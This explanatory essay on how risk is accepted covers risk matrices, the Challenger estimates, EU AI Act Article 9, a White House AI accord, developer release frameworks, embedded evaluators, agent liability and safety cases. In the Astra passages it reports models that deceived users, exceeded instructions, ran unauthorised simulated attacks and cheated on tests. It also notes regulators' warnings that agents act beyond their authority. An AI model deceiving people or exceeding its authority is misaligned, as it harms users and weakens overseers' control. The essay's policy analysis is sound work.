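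Ordinary software can cause irreversible harm too. A fault that permanently deletes customer records may cause no downtime, so it would not count against an availability budget. A company needs a separate, much stricter limit for such faults, and controls that take effect before the first loss.

### Do risk matrices put risks in the right order?

A risk matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. In the usual colour scheme, according to *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014), green risks are acceptable, red risks are unacceptable, and yellow risks should be reduced where reasonably possible. Users set the values along the edges themselves, which van Veen considers a weakness. Someone can therefore turn a red risk yellow by moving a boundary.

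In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. He also showed that when more severe hazards tend to be less likely, as is common, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The matrix in MIL-STD-882E can produce such a reversal. Suppose one hazard has a 2-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss, and another has a 900-in-a-million chance of causing a $9 million loss. The expected losses are $20 and $8,100. Both hazards count as "remote" under the standard's suggested probability bands, because that band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. But a $10 million loss is just large enough for the highest severity category, so the first hazard is "serious" and goes to an executive officer. A programme manager can accept the second, although its expected loss is 405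 times larger.

Expected loss is not the only reason to rate a hazard highly. An organisation may want senior people to see every hazard that could destroy an aircraft, however unlikely. That justifies the first hazard's high rating, but not the low rating of the second, which would cause almost the same loss far more often. Matrices are still useful for sorting hundreds of hazards when nobody has reliable figures. Where figures exist, the person who accepts the risk should see them as well as the colour.

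### What went wrong with the Challenger estimates?

Numerical estimates can mislead the person who signs off on a risk as badly as colour ratings can. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

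The shuttle had flown too few times to show which of these estimates was right. The previous 24 flights had all returned safely, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the risk was 1 in 100. By the rule of three, 24 successes only ruled out a risk above about 12%. Feynman also cited a safety officer's review of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which about 4% had failed. He allowed for the much more careful inspection that a crewed vehicle gets, but still thought that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

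The Challenger accident began with a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, but the shuttles had come back, so reviewers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance. In one case the gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint.

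In NASA's defence, complex machines always show some unexpected wear, and the agency would never fly if it stopped for every anomaly. Vaughan also found that the managers had largely followed their own rules, so following them more strictly would probably not have saved the Challenger crew. A better remedy is to write down before the first flight how much damage is acceptable, and to require a new decision for any damage beyond that limit.

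The people who accept the risk also have to hear the objections. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice under pressure, and the commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections.

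### Can anyone accept a risk on behalf of other people?

Challenger's crew had volunteered, but someone who accepts a risk of 1 in 100,000 has not thereby accepted a risk of 1 in 100. People who live beside a chemical plant may not have agreed to any risk.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without considering who gains and who loses, and an average can hide an unfair distribution. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in British homes was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. But HSE points out that tenants, often young, faced a greater risk where unscrupulous landlords avoided paying for simple safety checks. HSE responded with firm enforcement despite the low average.

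If every neighbour had to consent, one person could block a power station or railway that benefits millions. Britain instead sets a stricter limit on risk to the public and debates the risk openly. The tolerability framework began with Frank Layfield's inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. When HSE published the framework, it recalled the inquiry's view that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk".

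Public opinion can also lead to tighter controls than the level of risk alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licensing for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. The public consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from organisations responsible for young people.

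Such consultations give people a say, but those whose objections are overruled still bear the risk. Their protection depends on the limit on individual risk and on regulators' willingness to enforce it.

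## How is remaining risk accepted for language-model agents today?

Companies themselves accept most of the remaining risk from language-model agents, usually without stating how likely a serious harm may be. European law will soon require some of them to judge the risk acceptable, while American policy relies on voluntary promises. A business that uses an agent mostly sets its own conditions for that use, and may have to pay for the harm if those conditions are too loose.

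| Decision | Main evidence | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a high-risk AI system in the EU | A risk analysis, and tests against limits set in advance | The provider | National authorities, after their own checks or a complaint |
| Releasing a new model | Tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and evidence about safeguards | The developer's leadership | The developer's board, and outside assessors who can publish criticism |
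| Letting an agent act for a business | Whatever the business chooses to collect | The business | Insurers, by refusing cover, and customers, usually after the harm |

### What European law requires

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A refund agent would normally fall outside this group. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Both the residual risk from each hazard and that of the system as a whole must be acceptable, which avoids IEC 61508's weakness of considering hazardous events one at a time.

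Article 9 of the EU AI Act specifies neither a probability below which the remaining risk is acceptable nor who decides whether it is. In practice the provider decides, and for a hiring system the provider also assesses whether its own product complies. National authorities can investigate later, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design out risks "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, because it has no exception for safeguards that cost grossly more than they are worth. But the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and it mentions an "appropriate balance", so cost may still matter. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, called the Commission's original approach unworkable. It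 supported amendments that would make reasonableness and cost-benefit comparisons part of the judgement and require regulators to provide guidance.

The Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Suppose a provider decides before testing that its hiring system may wrongly reject at most one in 1,000 qualified applicants. By the rule of three, 3,000 representative tests without a wrongful rejection would support that limit. If a million qualified people then apply, the system could still wrongly reject 1,000 of them, and passing the test does not show whether that is acceptable. Another provider could choose a limit of one in 100 for the same kind of system. But setting the limit before testing prevents a provider from choosing one that fits the results.

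None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

General-purpose models have separate rules and a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code writes its own acceptance criteria for large-scale risks. It defines measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The tiers may include probability estimates, but the code doesn't set a tolerated probability.

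In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit this code and California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The framework overlaps with the company's older internal policy, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A statement that a model's risk is acceptable therefore needs to specify which definition the company used.

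### The White House accord

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 9. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, developers of frontier models should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including any attempt to break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. All of them should report to an independent committee of the company's board, which makes sure the company fixes the problems.

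The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly.

In early December, the signatories agreed on deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a weaker promise about the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to convene by the same date. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.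 A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before anyone has tested a control.

The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can perform them. The objection is still sound, because a favourable report is weak evidence unless readers know what the auditor was allowed to examine.

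An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 also allows the federal government to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, Newsday reports. Developers can decline to take part.

### How a developer decides to release a model

Developers' safety policies base release decisions mainly on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for stopping development or release if the safeguards were inadequate. The policies typically called for tests during training, before release and after release.

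Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI uses test results to judge whether a model's abilities reach either of two thresholds, High and Critical. It doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must do this during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

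The tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. This framework, Article 9 and the accord all omit a tolerated probability of harm, whereas aircraft manufacturers have a numerical limit on the probability of failure at each level of severity.

Tests before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When some of the company's staff used it, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. The company had accepted a risk on incomplete evidence, but few enough people were using the model that it could reverse the decision.

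OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI refused to release one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions.

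This refusal was costly for the company, which announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and it is good evidence that the process can stop a product. It is weaker evidence about the standard, because outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "the bar" how often a model may deceive its users and still pass. That same week, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

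In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision to scrap the model but objected to OpenAI being the one to decide. A developer loses customers when it delays a model, and a competitor may release one with similar faults. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The developer is best placed to make the first judgement about risk because it knows its model best. Companies in British industry are also responsible for their own risks, but a regulator can challenge their reasoning and stop the work. No regulator in the United States has a general power to do this when a developer releases a model. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That version cheated least in Gray Swan's comparison, which suggests that the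 delay may have been worthwhile.

### What outside assessors can do

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators examine their work from within the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

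OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements answer part of Desai's objection, because an assessor working inside the company can find problems that a test of the finished model would miss. The right to publish also makes it harder for managers to suppress a warning, as managers did before the Challenger launch. But the comparison with bank examiners is limited, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate their scope, and the authority that sends them can order the bank to change. An AI assessor who disagrees with a release can inform the public, which is most useful if the report comes out before the release.

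### What the business that deploys an agent takes on

A developer that releases a model accepts the risk of making it available. The developer cannot know whether a customer will use the model to draft emails or to delete databases, so each business separately decides what risk to accept from its own agent, largely by setting the agent's permissions. An agent that can only propose refunds leaves the business with a different residual risk from one that can pay them, even if both use the same model.

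Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the team behind the study of agent consistency, bases its advice on whether a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. With that review, moderate reliability may be enough. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks would make a useful assistant but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. The researchers recommend that businesses set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves the test environment, and that they repeat the tests at regular intervals.

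One estimate is that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will require between three and five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999% of actions succeeding), which no agent came close to in March 2026. This range is too simple as a general target because the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can do. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day with five nines fails about once in 100 days, which would be excellent for $20 refunds and intolerable for an action that could cause an explosion. A business can set a better target by starting from the total loss it can bear, as engineers do for a shut-off valve, and dividing it by the number of actions the agent will take to get the average loss it can accept per action.

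The researchers were responding to a NIST request for advice on securing agents. NIST has also published a first draft of a method called TEVV-Athlon. Pan and colleagues describe its four stages, in which an organisation states its objectives, designs evaluations for its own setting, takes measurements and questions the evidence. The organisation still has to decide what result is good enough.

The American brokerage regulator FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended. Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* that risk managers should take a more adversarial approach because of the uncertainty in generative AI.

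When an agent or chatbot harms a customer, the business that used it is the obvious party to claim against. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a British Columbia tribunal in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the same website, the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

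The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the Princeton researchers go too far when they write that the case established organisations' legal responsibility for what their agents produce. The tribunal also based its decision on a lack of reasonable care, so a business with good records of its tests and controls might have a better defence. But few businesses should expect a court to treat their software as a separate person.

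A business can try to pass the cost to its supplier through a contract, though suppliers usually cap their liability. If the refund agent costs 10 cents per request and handles 1,000 requests a day, a supplier that caps its liability at one year's fees would pay at most $36,500. Without a spending limit, a systematic fault could cost more than that on the first day. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract with the customer, but did not give the tribunal the relevant terms.

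Insurance can spread losses among many businesses, provided that their agents do not all fail at once. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an agent's mistake. It should expect about ten claims a year, totaling $1 million. If the failures are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and losses come only from a fault they all share, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The average yearly loss is still $1 million, but the insurer needs enough money to pay $100 million in a single year.

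Insurers therefore have reason to exclude such losses or demand evidence of controls. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Desai mentions one possible form of evidence, a scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an ordinary audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. A certificate could still be out of date for weeks if the supplier changes the model between tests.

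### Should anyone set a number?

Supporters of numerical thresholds want developers to state the highest probability of a given harm that they will accept. Outsiders could then compare that number with other companies' choices and with the risks that society tolerates elsewhere. Without a number, two managers can agree that OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk even if one puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a million. The Princeton researchers also support reliability targets for agents, and point to aviation as a model.

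Critics reply that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Suppose a developer promises to keep the yearly chance that its model helps someone cause a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 10,000. The developer has no record of such attacks to count, and the probability depends on what attackers will try. If careful estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, whether the developer meets its limit can depend on which expert it chooses, and the figure it publishes can look far more certain than it is. The estimates for the space shuttle had the same weakness.

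Each argument is right about a different kind of risk. A company can measure how often its agent issues a wrong refund, so it has little excuse for not setting a limit. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a threshold is useful for stating the developer's goal, but the developer should not decide to release a model because its calculated risk falls just below that threshold. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly recommends using tolerated risk levels to help decide how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, then relying mainly on those capability limits for the decision itself.

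A safety case is a possible middle position. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that uses evidence and a structured argument to show that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, and describes it as useful for both companies' own decisions and government regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise stresses that the argument must be defensible and tied to a stated context.

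A safety case for the refund agent might include the claim that the agent can never pay out more than $2,000 a day. The argument would be that every payment passes through a program that keeps a running total, and the evidence would be tests of that program. A reviewer could ask whether the agent can also issue store credit, which the program may not count. A second claim, that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is wrong, would rest on test runs, which the company would have to repeat after each model update. The case can therefore include numbers where they exist, and critics can challenge specific assumptions because they are written down.

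The weakness of safety cases is that a company can write a persuasive one for a decision it has already made. They work in nuclear power and aviation partly because an independent regulator can reject them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of aircraft safety cases will be hard.

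### Is human error the right comparison?

Businesses often ask whether an agent makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, so that they don't have to choose an absolute limit. This resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the old one. The comparison is a fair starting point, since it is hard to justify refusing an agent that errs on 0.5% of cases if the staff err on 1%.

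The objection is that an average doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose a company handles a million refund requests a year. Its clerks get 1% of them wrong, and because the clerks make different mistakes, the total is close to 10,000 every year. An agent gets only 0.2% wrong in a normal year, or 2,000. But each year there is a 5% chance that a model update introduces a fault that affects 10% of requests and goes unnoticed for three months, adding 25,000 errors. The agent averages 2,000 + 0.05 × 25,000 = 3,250 errors a year, about a third of the clerks' total, but in about one year in 20 it makes 27,000.

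For refunds, the company should probably still choose the agent, because it can find and repay the affected customers. The answer could be different for an agent that rejects job applicants or changes medical records, because some of the 27,000 people might suffer irreversible harm. The agent may also misjudge the same people every time. An applicant whom a human recruiter misjudges can apply to another company, but that may not help an applicant whom the agent misjudges if the other company uses the same model.

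People can also share a mistake, as when a badly written manual misleads every clerk in a company. Retraining them all takes time, whereas a developer can correct a model's fault for all its users with one update, but this is an advantage only if someone notices the fault quickly. A business comparing an agent with its staff therefore needs to know the size and duration of the worst plausible shared failure, as well as their average error rates.
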